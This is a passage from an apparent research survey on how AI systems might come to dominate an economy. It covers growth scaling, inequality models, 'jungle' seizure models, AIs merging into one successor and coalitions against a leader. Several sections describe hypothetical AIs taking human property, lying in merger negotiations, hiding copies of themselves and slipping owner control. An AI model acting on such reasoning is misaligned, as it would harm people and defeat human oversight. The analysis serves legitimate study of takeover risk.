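This argument leaves out renting. People who own land that AIs could use better can rent it to them, and then the land produces 10 units without anyone seizing it. Inefficiency alone therefore gives AIs a motive to take only what people insist on using themselves, such as the places where they live. An AI that took anything else would gain by not paying rent, but it would gain the same by robbing another AI. People are the easier target because they may be unable to defend themselves. The post considers whether people could upload themselves (run copies of their minds on computers) and live off rent, but argues that even uploaded humans might use resources very inefficiently compared with AIs.

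Guive Assadi defends a position close to Hanson's in *The case for AI property rights*. He would let AIs own property so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. He argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because once it becomes normal everyone fears being next. He also expects property rights to improve safety. Companies would have to persuade their AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them, so they would have a commercial reason to build AIs that share the companies' aims.

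English landowners are an awkward case for him. They enclosed the commons, often by Act of Parliament, and kept their own estates, so a legal system can take one class's property while still protecting another's. AIs might likewise protect their own property but not humans'. But an AI may also expect newer models to make it obsolete, leaving it in the position people are in now, so it would want the law to protect owners who are no longer useful. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *48*, 2026), Assadi discusses why AIs might fear being the next to lose their property and argues that even AIs that never become obsolete may not end human property rights.

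The strength of that fear depends partly on how easily AIs can adopt one another's improvements. An old AI that can install what newer ones have learned has little reason to worry about becoming obsolete, or to care what happens to owners who can't be upgraded. If designs stay incompatible, old AIs and humans share an interest in secure property.

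## How one agent can pull ahead when technology is equal

Three agents that share every method can hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's capital indefinitely, but only if all three grow at the same rate and nobody gambles or steals. If any of these conditions fails, one agent can pull ahead even though it knows nothing the others don't. The examples below use invented numbers to show how.

### An AI that trades away all its innovations

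In 2008, Hanson asked why an AI's innovations would not soon spread to its competitors, and he assumed that this would keep them level. One reader later suggested that it might not. If an AI's rate of innovation rises more than in proportion to its size, the largest AI could trade away all its discoveries, still be more productive than its smaller competitors, and keep growing.

The same reader then realised that one large AI should be compared with several small ones of the same total size. Small AIs that work separately may solve the same problems twice. If ten of them each make ten discoveries a year, and half of their hundred discoveries are repeats, one AI of their combined size could make twice as many distinct discoveries without being any cleverer per chip. The reader had three doubts, though: companies don't seem to work this way, the comparison with brains is less clear, and Yudkowsky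 may have had a different idea in mind.

To see how much size could matter, suppose that an agent's capital $K$ grows according to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = K^{1.2}$$

Two agents with identical methods start with 2 units and 1 unit of capital. The larger agent adds about 2.3 times as much capital as the smaller one in the same time.

| Time | Larger agent | Smaller agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
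| 1 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 43 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 690 | 98 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 572,000 | 3,125 | 183 |

The larger agent's share of the total rises from 67 to 99.5 per cent, and most of the change comes at the end. Soon after time 4, the equation gives that agent infinite capital, so something must slow its growth before then.

The reader's argument needs another step, however. An innovation that everybody uses speeds up everybody's growth, so an AI doesn't gain on its rivals just by being the most inventive. Either the rivals must pay it for its innovations, or its size must make the same methods work better for it than for them. Suppose instead that both agents' research goes into a common stock, so that each one's growth rate depends on their combined size:

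$$\frac{dK_i}{dt} = K_i\,(K_1 + K_2)^{0.2}$$

Growth still accelerates, but by the same amount for both agents. The table compares the two cases at time 3.

| Growth rate depends on | Larger agent | Smaller agent | Larger agent's share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own size | 690 | 98 | 88 |
| Combined size | 1,946 | 973 | 67 |

The larger agent ends up almost three times as rich with the common stock as without it, so it should contribute if it wants wealth. It may still choose not to contribute if it wants control, because it would be further ahead, though poorer.

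### What limits the size of one AI

Cities provide some evidence that size is an advantage. *Universities Scale Like Cities* describes research by Bettencourt, West and their colleagues, who found that a city's economic output and capacity for innovation rise with its population to the power of about 1.15. A city twice as large would produce about 2.2 times as much, because its people can specialise more and have more contact with one another.

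It is less certain that larger cities produce more inventions per person. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* found that patents rose more than in proportion to population across cities of over 10,000 people. When the analysis covered only cities of over 50,000, it could not rule out that patents rose simply in proportion to population. A city is also made up of independent people who exchange ideas. If that contact is what makes large cities productive, a group of small AIs that trade information freely might get the same benefit as one large AI.

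Large size can also make an organisation less efficient. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) explains that members of an organisation often act in their own interests. Colleagues notice this less easily in a large group and may help to hide it if they benefit too. Each extra layer of management also delays information. Wu expects an AI to avoid most of these losses, because all its parts can have the same goals and good hardware can keep delays short.

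Coordination does add a lot of work for present AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the number of turns agents took grew with the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so ten times as many agents would need about 53 times as many turns. The overhead ranged from 58 to 515 per cent, depending on how the agents worked together. It had no clear direct effect on how well the agents performed, so coordination mainly required more computation.

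Better organisation can reduce that overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that efficiency did not rise steadily as the number of agents grew, and proposed a structured "surgical team" to control the overhead. Both papers studied groups of separate agents, so their findings may be a poor guide to a single system whose parts developed together.

Distance sets a firmer limit. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, and a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes 200 million in that time. An AI spread across several continents would have to let its parts do much of their thinking separately. But a group of small AIs in the same places would have the same delays, so distance reduces the advantage of being one large AI without giving the small ones an advantage.

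Wu also expects limits on energy and hardware to slow a leader down. By Wu's estimate, the 2016 version of the Go-playing system AlphaGo used over 164,000 watts, while a human player uses about 20. Wu argues that these limits would give competitors time to catch up, especially if the leader's progress slows as it advances. This argument holds only if the limits affect the leader more than its competitors, who also need energy and hardware.

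In the example with starting sizes of 2 and 1, suppose that extra size stops raising an agent's growth rate above 100 units. The larger agent reaches 100 first and then grows at a constant percentage rate while the smaller one is still speeding up. By the time the smaller agent reaches 100, the larger one has about 508, and the ratio then stays at 5.1. A limit on returns to size can therefore stop the larger agent's relative lead from growing, but doesn't reduce it.

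### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that outgrew all the others could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country can then use its output to build more of them, which increases output further. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

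In his simplest case, countries don't trade and each one's growth rate rises with its own output, so the largest economy eventually produces nearly everything. With trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and the United States might reach that share alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent.

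No country can currently make advanced chips by itself, so ending trade would be expensive. But if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss if growth were fast enough to make it up within weeks or months. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

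Davidson is least certain about the spread of technology. American AIs would be most valuable if they could direct workers and machines everywhere. But if they showed workers in German factories how to build robots, those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. American companies would compete to sell such services, and the government would have to stop them. He tentatively thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, which would mean leaving the common stock in the example above.

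The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 100 people have equal shares, 51 of them can band together and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might not want to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

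Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output for a while and claims 90 per cent of the energy and materials in the solar system. When the other countries catch up in technology, they will still have only a tenth of the resources. As in the example where one agent got a rival's methods ten years late, it matters when the others get equal technology.

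Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, but he finds it surprisingly plausible. He imagines a company with a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human level, but he later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if AI first made great progress in software. The company could also only grow this way if the government didn't intervene.

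### Unequal saving

Agents of the same size can grow apart if one saves more than the other. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and A reinvests 30 per cent of its output while B reinvests 20 per cent. Before wear, which affects both equally, A's capital grows at a rate of 0.15 a year and B's at 0.10. The ratio between them doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.2)} = 13.9 \text{ years}$$

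If both agents adopt a technology that is ten times as productive, the ratio of A's capital to the other's doubles in 1.4 years. If they start with equal capital, A would need about 92 years to own 99 per cent of their combined capital with the old technology, but only about nine with the new one. The new technology raises both agents' productivity by the same factor, but it multiplies the effect of the difference in saving.

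In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect full automation to increase inequality without limit, until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors control almost everything. They build on economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich pull ahead because they save more and get higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. Hammers are worth less when there aren't enough people to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its value fell and the value of other people's work rose. If machines can also do the work, this effect no longer limits inequality.

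In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht examines the claim that a worldwide progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. He points out that the argument combines several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

In the example with A and B, a tax of 5 per cent a year on A's capital alone would hold the ratio steady. With the more productive technology, the tax would have to be 50 per cent. B could instead protect its share by saving the same fraction of its output as A. This would at first cut B's consumption by an eighth, from 80 to 70 per cent of its output.

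### Fair bets that end with one winner

Agents with the same wealth, knowledge and saving habits can still end up unequal through luck. In the yard-sale model, pairs of agents meet at random and toss a fair coin for a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. Suppose A has 100 units, B has 50, and the fraction is 20 per cent. If B wins and then loses, its wealth goes from 50 to 60 to 48. If it loses and then wins, its wealth goes from 50 to 40 to 48. Either way, each agent has won once, but B has lost 2 units to A.

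A win multiplies B's wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one win and one loss leave B with 96 per cent of what it had, a decline of about 2 per cent per round. After 50 wins and 50 losses, B would have 13 per cent of its starting wealth. Its average wealth across all possible outcomes would still equal its starting wealth, because a rare run of luck would make it very rich.

The physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced the model in 2002 in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*. In a simulation of 1,000 agents, each trade paired two agents, who each staked as much as the poorer one had and divided the total at random. After 15 million trades, more than 99 per cent of the agents had nothing.

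Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one agent always ends up with everything. They use the sum of the squared shares, which is the Herfindahl index. If the stake is a share $\omega$ of all wealth, a fair bet raises the index on average by

$$2\omega^2$$

In the example, $\omega$ is 10/150, and the index rises on average from 0.556 to 0.564. Since the index can't exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink to zero, which happens only when at most one agent has anything left to bet.

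Each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its initial share, so the agent that started ahead can still lose. B would win one time in three. Börgers and Greengard show that these odds hold even if some agents stake less out of caution.

The poorer agent can still lose wealth when the payoffs somewhat favour it. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, the mathematician Bruce Boghosian considers a poorer agent that gains 20 per cent of its wealth when it wins and loses 17 per cent when it loses. It profits on average, but after five wins and five losses it has 98 per cent of its original wealth.

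The result depends on how the agents set the stake. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that if the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth, the distribution becomes stable, because the rich have more to lose. But at 10 per cent, A would risk 10 units to win 5 from B, so it would refuse. According to *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), this version is called the theft-and-fraud model because agents would need to deceive anyone richer into trading with them. In the yard-sale model, both agents risk the same amount, and neither has a strategic reason to refuse.

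### Redistribution and partial oligarchy

A tax that takes a fraction of everyone's wealth and divides the proceeds equally prevents one agent from owning everything, however low the tax is. With three agents and a tax of 1 per cent a round, each always has at least a third of 1 per cent of the total wealth. One agent could still dominate, since the richest could have over 99 per cent.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, studied what happens when the coin also favours the richer agent. They write $\tau$ for the strength of redistribution and $\zeta$ for the strength of the rich agent's advantage. In a large population, the richest agent's long-run share is

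$$1 - \frac{\tau}{\zeta} \quad \text{if } \zeta > \tau$$

and practically zero otherwise. With redistribution at 0.2 and the advantage at 0.5, one agent holds 60 per cent. If the advantage falls to 0.2, the oligarch disappears. The formula is less accurate for small populations, so it is only a rough guide to a contest among a few AIs.

Boghosian suggests that several former Soviet republics crossed this threshold after 1991, when redistribution fell sharply and privatisation gave the rich new advantages. A later version of the model that allows for debt matches the distribution of American wealth over three decades to within a sixth of a per cent. The best fit for 2016 puts the advantage of the rich at 0.050 and redistribution at 0.036. Other processes could produce the same distribution, so the close fit doesn't prove that chance produced it. Redistribution among AIs would require a body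 strong enough to collect the tax.

### When a payment for information is a gamble

Boghosian and colleagues interpret the coin toss as a mistake about price, which one party might make because the other knows more. This fits purchases of information well, since buyers often can't inspect what they are paying for. A buyer that pays 60 for an insight worth either 90 or 30 gains or loses 30, just as if it had tossed a coin.

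Such purchases resemble yard-sale bets if prices are right on average, the possible pricing error is large compared with the poorer agent's wealth, and the exchange creates little new value. An insight that makes the buyer more productive does create value. If each trade puts 20 per cent of the buyer's wealth at stake, a gain of about 2 per cent of that wealth per trade is enough to keep it from shrinking, although the buyer's share of total wealth may still fall if the seller gains more.

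Smaller stakes also help a lot, because the typical loss per round is about half the square of the stake. At a stake of 2 per cent, an agent typically loses only 0.02 per cent of its wealth a round. But AIs might trade very often, and after 10,000 rounds at that stake, the poorer agent would typically have about 13 per cent of its wealth left. Letting agents inspect information before paying for it, for example with the sealed hardware that Stephenson and colleagues propose, would remove much of the gamble.

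### Taking instead of trading

The agents discussed so far respect one another's property. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, instead starts from the "jungle" economy of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which stronger agents take what they want from weaker ones. Taking uses up no resources, and weaker agents can't form alliances. An AI that is stronger than everyone else and can always use more resources ends up with all of them.

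An agent can take only from strictly weaker agents. If shared technology made three agents exactly equal in strength, they would keep their shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but if one became even slightly stronger than the others, it would take everything.

Agents with equal technology may still differ in strength, because strength can also depend on resources. In that case, an agent with 50 per cent of the resources would be stronger than either of two rivals with 30 and 20 per cent. Real agents can form alliances, and the two smaller ones together would match the largest, but they would have to act early. If the largest agent seized the smallest one's share first, it would hold 70 per cent against the remaining rival's 30.

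The jungle also leaves out the advantage of defence. Wu argues that competitors need only enough power to resist a would-be ruler, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to rule.

Gans then considers an AI that starts with no strength and must pay to acquire it. Suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly from the weakest person, at strength 0, to the strongest, at strength 1. An AI that reaches strength $y$ can seize $100y$ units. If reaching that strength costs $40y^2$, each increase gains the AI more than it costs, so the AI goes all the way to 1, seizing 100 units and spending 40. If the cost is $100y^2$, the AI does best by stopping at 0.5, where it seizes 50 units, spends 25 and takes nothing from the stronger half of humanity. The model holds people's strength fixed. If they could use the same technology to strengthen themselves, the AI would have to spend more.

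### Why an AI might choose to stay weak

Gans argues that an AI might decline to acquire power even if it could. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. If an AI that wants to make paperclips created such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger than its creator and would want resources for its own purpose, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI therefore never switches the specialist on, because it foresees this outcome.

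The paperclip AI can safely create a research AI, because the research AI can't seize anything and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI won't create a specialist in power either, for the same reason. All of the AIs remain weak and get what they need by trading, so Gans concludes that the paperclip AI can't make people worse off.

The paperclip AI might try to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes, but Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep accumulating power in case it needed more. An AI that could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals would need no specialist and would have no reason to hold back. Gans says his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible.

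Competition gives an AI more reason to risk creating a specialist that might turn on it. Suppose an AI has 100 units and would have 300 with a loyal specialist, but would lose everything if the specialist turned on it. With no rivals, it should create the specialist only if the chance of loyalty is above one in three. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival robs it of everything while it is weak, going without the specialist is worth only 40 units on average. If a loyal specialist could protect it from the rival, creating one is worth the risk when the chance of loyalty is above about 13 per cent.

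Wu's case for very large AIs assumes that all the parts of an AI reliably share its goals. An AI that could guarantee this could also trust a specialist in power, so the same ability would remove both a limit on its size and its reason for restraint. If AIs shared the method, they would all lose their reason for restraint at about the same time.

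## How several AIs could become one by agreement

If AIs could guarantee the goals of every AI they created, rival AIs might not need to fight. They could build one successor together and hand everything over to it. That would produce a single dominant agent without any of them defeating the others. But the AIs would first have to share what they know until their beliefs agreed, settle how much each one's goals should count, and bind themselves to the result. The process could fail at any of these steps.

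### From shared evidence to shared beliefs

The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two rational people must assign an event the same probability if two conditions hold. First, they have the same prior, which is the probability they would give the event before seeing any private evidence. Second, their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

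The two bettors, A and B, have signals that are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively. Both begin by giving an event a 50 per cent chance. A's signal suggests it will happen and B's suggests it won't, so A's estimate becomes 80 per cent and B's 30. When they announce these estimates, each can work out what the other saw. The odds are now $0.8 \times 0.3$ to $0.2 \times 0.7$, so both arrive at 63 per cent without exchanging any raw data.

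A and B would still disagree if they had different priors. If B had started at 20 per cent, the same two signals would leave B at 30 per cent and A at 63 per cent. Stronger evidence would shrink the gap. If the evidence were a thousand times more likely when the event was coming than when it wasn't, A would reach 99.9 per cent and B 99.6 per cent. But AIs with different designs and training may not start from the same prior, and they may have little evidence to share on some questions, such as who would win a war between AIs.

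The AIs also have to believe each other. An AI that wants a better deal may gain by exaggerating its chance of winning a war, and its rival knows this. Aumann's theorem applies to the estimates agents actually hold, so an announcement from an agent with a reason to lie may not be enough to bring their estimates into agreement.

Even honest agreement can leave useful evidence unshared. Suppose A and B each hold one of the two signals from Qian's synergy test, which reveal the event only in combination. Both give the event a 50 per cent chance, so they agree and learn nothing from each other's estimates. Exchanging evidence is therefore safer than exchanging conclusions. Even in Qian's four other arrangements of signals, combining the estimates of separate Claude agents by formula gave a result that differed in value by up to 0.466 nats, in either direction, from the estimate of one agent that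 saw all their signals.

### Agreeing on the facts but not the goals

Suppose two AIs, A and B, agree on exactly how much electricity a dam will produce. A wants the electricity to prove theorems, and B wants it to make steel. More information about the dam won't settle who should get the electricity.

Hibbard (2015) suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AIs with different owners may share their models of the world and then negotiate a common utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The AIs would do this to protect the people they serve, since competition between superintelligent systems could end very badly for some of those people.

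Hibbard's designs combine the values of many people into one utility function by giving each person a weight. A company might set the weights by how many shares each person owns, while a public system might count everyone equally and give extra attention to the least satisfied. AIs that negotiated a common function would also have to agree on weights. Hibbard doubted that anyone could easily enforce a single system among competing companies and nations. He also worried that if someone did, the system would have absolute power over humanity and people would be tempted to abuse that power.

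### Building a joint successor

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but managers and workers in the larger company may pursue their own aims. Two AIs could avoid this by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their information and property. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

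Suppose each AI at the dam gets a value of 3 if they fail to agree. One of their three other options is a joint project that uses theorems to improve steelmaking and steel to build computers.

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| All the electricity to A | 10 | 0 |
| Joint project | 7 | 7 |
| All the electricity to B | 0 | 10 |

If $w$ is the weight on A's goals, the successor chooses the plan with the highest value of

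$$wU_A + (1-w)U_B$$

The successor chooses the joint project when $w$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the AIs settle on 0.6 because A is stronger. Giving A all the electricity then scores 6, the joint project scores 7, and giving B all the electricity scores 4, so the successor chooses the joint project. But if A claims that the joint project is worth only 4 to it, the project's score drops to 5.2 and the successor gives A all the electricity. A's lie raises its own result from 7 to 10 and cuts B's from 7 to zero. If B suspects this in advance, it will refuse to merge, and both will be left with 3.

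Honest AIs can have trouble with a weighted average too. Suppose each unit of energy produces three units of what A wants or two units of what B wants. With equal weights, the successor uses all the energy for A's goal, even if half of it came from B. The AIs could adjust the weights, but they may not know in advance which goal will take less energy to pursue. Dividing the energy would be safer for B, though it would give up some of the gains from merging.

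Differences in belief cause a further complication. Dai's proposal was to average the two AIs' priors as well as their utility functions. But if they disagree about an event, both may prefer a successor that maximises

$$w_A \sum_x p_A(x)\,U_A(x) + w_B \sum_x p_B(x)\,U_B(x)$$

where $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the probabilities they gave outcome $x$. Once $x$ has happened, the weights on their goals are in the ratio $w_A p_A(x)$ to $w_B p_B(x)$. In effect, the AIs have bet their influence over the successor.

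The weights change in the same way as the wealth of Kelly's bettors. With equal starting weights and probabilities of 80 and 30 per cent, A's weight again rises to 73 per cent if the event happens and falls to 22 per cent if it doesn't. Using its own probability, each agent expects an average weight of 63 per cent, so both prefer the bet to a fixed weight of half. After many such bets, even a merger that began with equal weights can give nearly all the weight to the better forecaster's goals, just as the better-informed agent took nearly all the wealth in the betting pool.

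### Checking the successor and keeping the deal

An agreement between AIs is worth little if one of them can break it. Suppose A would beat B in a war nine times out of ten, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A ruling on nine of the numbers and B on the tenth. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway and would probably win. B's chance of defeat would rise from 90 to 99 per cent, so B has no reason to roll.

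A joint successor might solve this problem because, after the merger, neither AI would have the means to fight. Dai argued that the AIs would need to check the successor only while building it, which seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. They could build it at a site they both watched and transfer their property to it gradually. If each moved 5 per cent at a time, neither would ever have given up much more than the other.

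A gradual transfer doesn't help if the successor has a hidden flaw that favours one side, or if one AI has kept a copy of itself on a computer the other doesn't know about. Today's neural networks would also be hard to check, because their goals, if they have any, are spread through billions of weights and nobody can reliably identify them. Two AIs could train a network together and still disagree about what goals it had learned.

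AIs that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goals. Dai thought they might need a trusted third party to verify the changes. The process could then stop with two large groups, because no third party would be left to verify changes between them.

People may also prevent a merger by keeping control of their AIs. If an owner can shut down an AI or change its goals, the AI can't promise that its successor will keep to a deal. Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* makes this point about corrigible AIs, which accept correction from people. It concludes that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with others. It also argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That would weaken Hanson's hope that AIs would respect human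 property because they relied on the same laws.

### Whether self-improvement leads to one design

The AIs might not have to negotiate if they all turned into the same AI. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) conjectured that every AI trying to reach superintelligence by improving itself would end up with the same software architecture. If intelligence has an upper limit, the AIs would all eventually reach it. They would then shorten their code to run faster, until each found the smallest program with that level of ability. Yampolskiy took this to imply a singleton.

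He also thought that such AIs could cooperate without communicating, even across cosmological distances, since each could predict the others by simulating itself. He titled this part of the paper "RSI Convergence Theorem" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), but he called the idea an intuition and did not prove it. He wrote that it could fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if several different programs are equally short and capable, or if the AIs specialise in different environments.

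The link between short code and speed is also doubtful. A short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, but no computer could finish the calculation. A longer program that stores useful knowledge can be much faster. AIs that run on different hardware or do different work might therefore settle on different designs even if they were equally intelligent.

AIs with identical designs can still have different goals. When two copies of a chess program play each other, each tries to win. Two copies of an AI instructed to "make my owner rich" have opposing aims if their owners compete. Most leading language models use the transformer architecture, but the companies that build them are still rivals. Yampolskiy's conjecture is more useful for the earlier stages of a merger, since AIs with the same design would find it easier to share knowledge and inspect each other.

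### One AI for a whole economy

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) gives a reason why one AI might come to control an economy even if different AIs never merge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Large companies have an advantage in many industries, but the cost of coordinating people with different aims limits their size. Like Wu, Dai expected copies of one AI with shared aims to avoid most of that cost.

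Suppose each worker produces 100 units of value, and each pair of workers costs the company 0.1 units in supervision and disputes. The company does best with about 1,000 workers. If using identical AIs reduces the cost per pair to a hundredth of that, the best size is about 100,000. The company's size is still limited, so the AI would run the whole economy only if coordination costs became very small.

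A merger can also remove wasteful pricing. Suppose a company sells $100 - P$ units of a product at price $P$, and the product needs a part that only one other company supplies. Both the product and the part cost nothing to make. If the companies are separate, the supplier charges 50 for the part and the other company charges 75 for the product. They sell 25 units and make 1,875 between them. If they merge, they charge 50 for the product, sell 50 units and make 2,500, so their customers benefit too. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete those that refused.

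The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed in the comments that AI could remove many conflicts of interest within companies. But in his experience, large companies were also hard to coordinate because their plans were too complicated to understand, even when he shared the company's aims. Dai answered that the AI could run divisions almost like separate companies and step in only when coordination was worthwhile. Shah worried that these divisions might have no outside competitors to show which of them were inefficient. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem, while Dai remained unsure because Hanson had said that even agents with identical values could coordinate badly.

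They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected existing institutions to stop companies from becoming too powerful, so he worried most about governments that no longer answered to their people. He pointed out that inefficient countries don't just vanish. Dai replied that they would lose influence as others grew faster, and that military competition would push them to centralise. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, but he admitted that the example was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory.

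Economies of scale within countries don't explain why one country would dominate. If five countries have equally good AIs and each puts its economy under a single AI, there are five powerful agents. For a single agent to dominate, they would still have to merge, or one would have to outgrow the rest.

### Coalitions against a leader

The other AIs might also join forces to stop a leader. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that coalitions make it less likely that one AI ends up in control. He calls that outcome monotheism, and uses polytheism for a future with many AIs of roughly similar power. He describes the discussion as highly speculative.

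Millidge thinks a leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage through self-improvement only if it doubles its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as he says is common today, a leader six months ahead has time for only one or two rounds of self-improvement. He acknowledges that an AI might improve faster by learning new skills without retraining. A leader could also try to sabotage its rivals' computers, so the balance between attack and defence matters.

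If the leader fails to win quickly, it may still grow faster than its rivals because it is larger. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where more land supports more people and research, which help the player conquer more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps getting further ahead, but human opponents see the danger and unite against the leader. In Millidge's experience, shifting alliances eventually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength, or occasionally three.

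To stop a leading AI, the others have to unite before it becomes as powerful as all of them together. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of all power and four rivals share the other 60. If the leader's power relative to theirs doubles every six months, it will match their combined power in about three and a half months. The rivals also have to stay united, but the leader can break up their alliance by offering one of them a better deal, just as an outsider can break up an exchange club.

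Millidge acknowledges that games exaggerate the effect. Players can communicate instantly and usually care only about winning, while historical states communicated slowly and had other aims. AIs would probably communicate quickly too, but they might also care about things other than relative power, in which case they could escape the stalemate. Millidge suggests that they might divide the universe in proportion to their power on Earth to avoid endless conflict.

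### When a coalition is a singleton

A group can be very effective without a single decision-maker. The post *AGIs as collectives* suggests it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating AIs as one AGI, because together they can do more than any one of them can alone. It compares them to humanity, which overtook chimpanzees through the shared culture of millions of people. But humanity did this without a world government, and people have fought one another throughout history.

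Members of a coalition can agree on how to treat outsiders while remaining rivals. European powers divided most of Africa among themselves in the late nineteenth century, then went to war with each other in 1914. AIs might similarly agree to take resources from people without becoming a singleton.

By Bostrom's definition, a coalition is a singleton only if it has a single top-level agency that can prevent both internal and external threats. A defensive alliance whose members can leave doesn't qualify. Four AIs that merge completely don't qualify either while an equally strong fifth AI remains outside. If the fifth then joins them, or they become strong enough to control it, the result is a singleton.

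A treaty in which two equally powerful blocs split the resources of space in half is harder to classify. If each bloc keeps to the deal only because the other could retaliate, the treaty is a balance of power, and a bloc that later holds 80 per cent of all power can demand more. If the blocs have built an enforcement body that neither can resist, the treaty creates a singleton, even though they keep separate property and goals. Millidge's proposed division of the universe could be either, depending on whether it would survive a change in relative power.

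A coalition that starts as a defence against a singleton can become one itself. To stop a strong leader, its members may need a shared command and a way to punish members who leave. If they keep both after winning, power has moved from several AIs to the body that commands them.

### Agents that make the same choice

Language-model agents can reach agreement without anyone designing a treaty for them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a game in which two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and knew nothing about the rest of the group. The researchers tested 11 pairs of words with four models from Alibaba, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. To simulate large groups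 with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history.

Most groups settled on one word, and which word they chose was more predictable in larger groups. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between "White" and "African", 60 per cent of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72 per cent of groups of ten, 98 per cent of groups of 100 and practically 100 per cent of groups of 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

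With some word pairs, agents that began with no preference developed a strong shared one, and with others the group adopted the word its members had initially disfavoured. For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but groups of the Alibaba and Microsoft models settled on "her" while groups of the OpenAI and Meta models settled on "his". Large groups of the Meta model failed to agree on two of the pairs.

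A shared word is a convention, like driving on the left, which even enemies will follow to avoid a crash. The game rewarded agents only for matching, so neither had to give anything up to agree, and a group that agreed on a word had not agreed on anything else. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Flint and colleagues suggest studying mixed groups and more realistic networks in future work.

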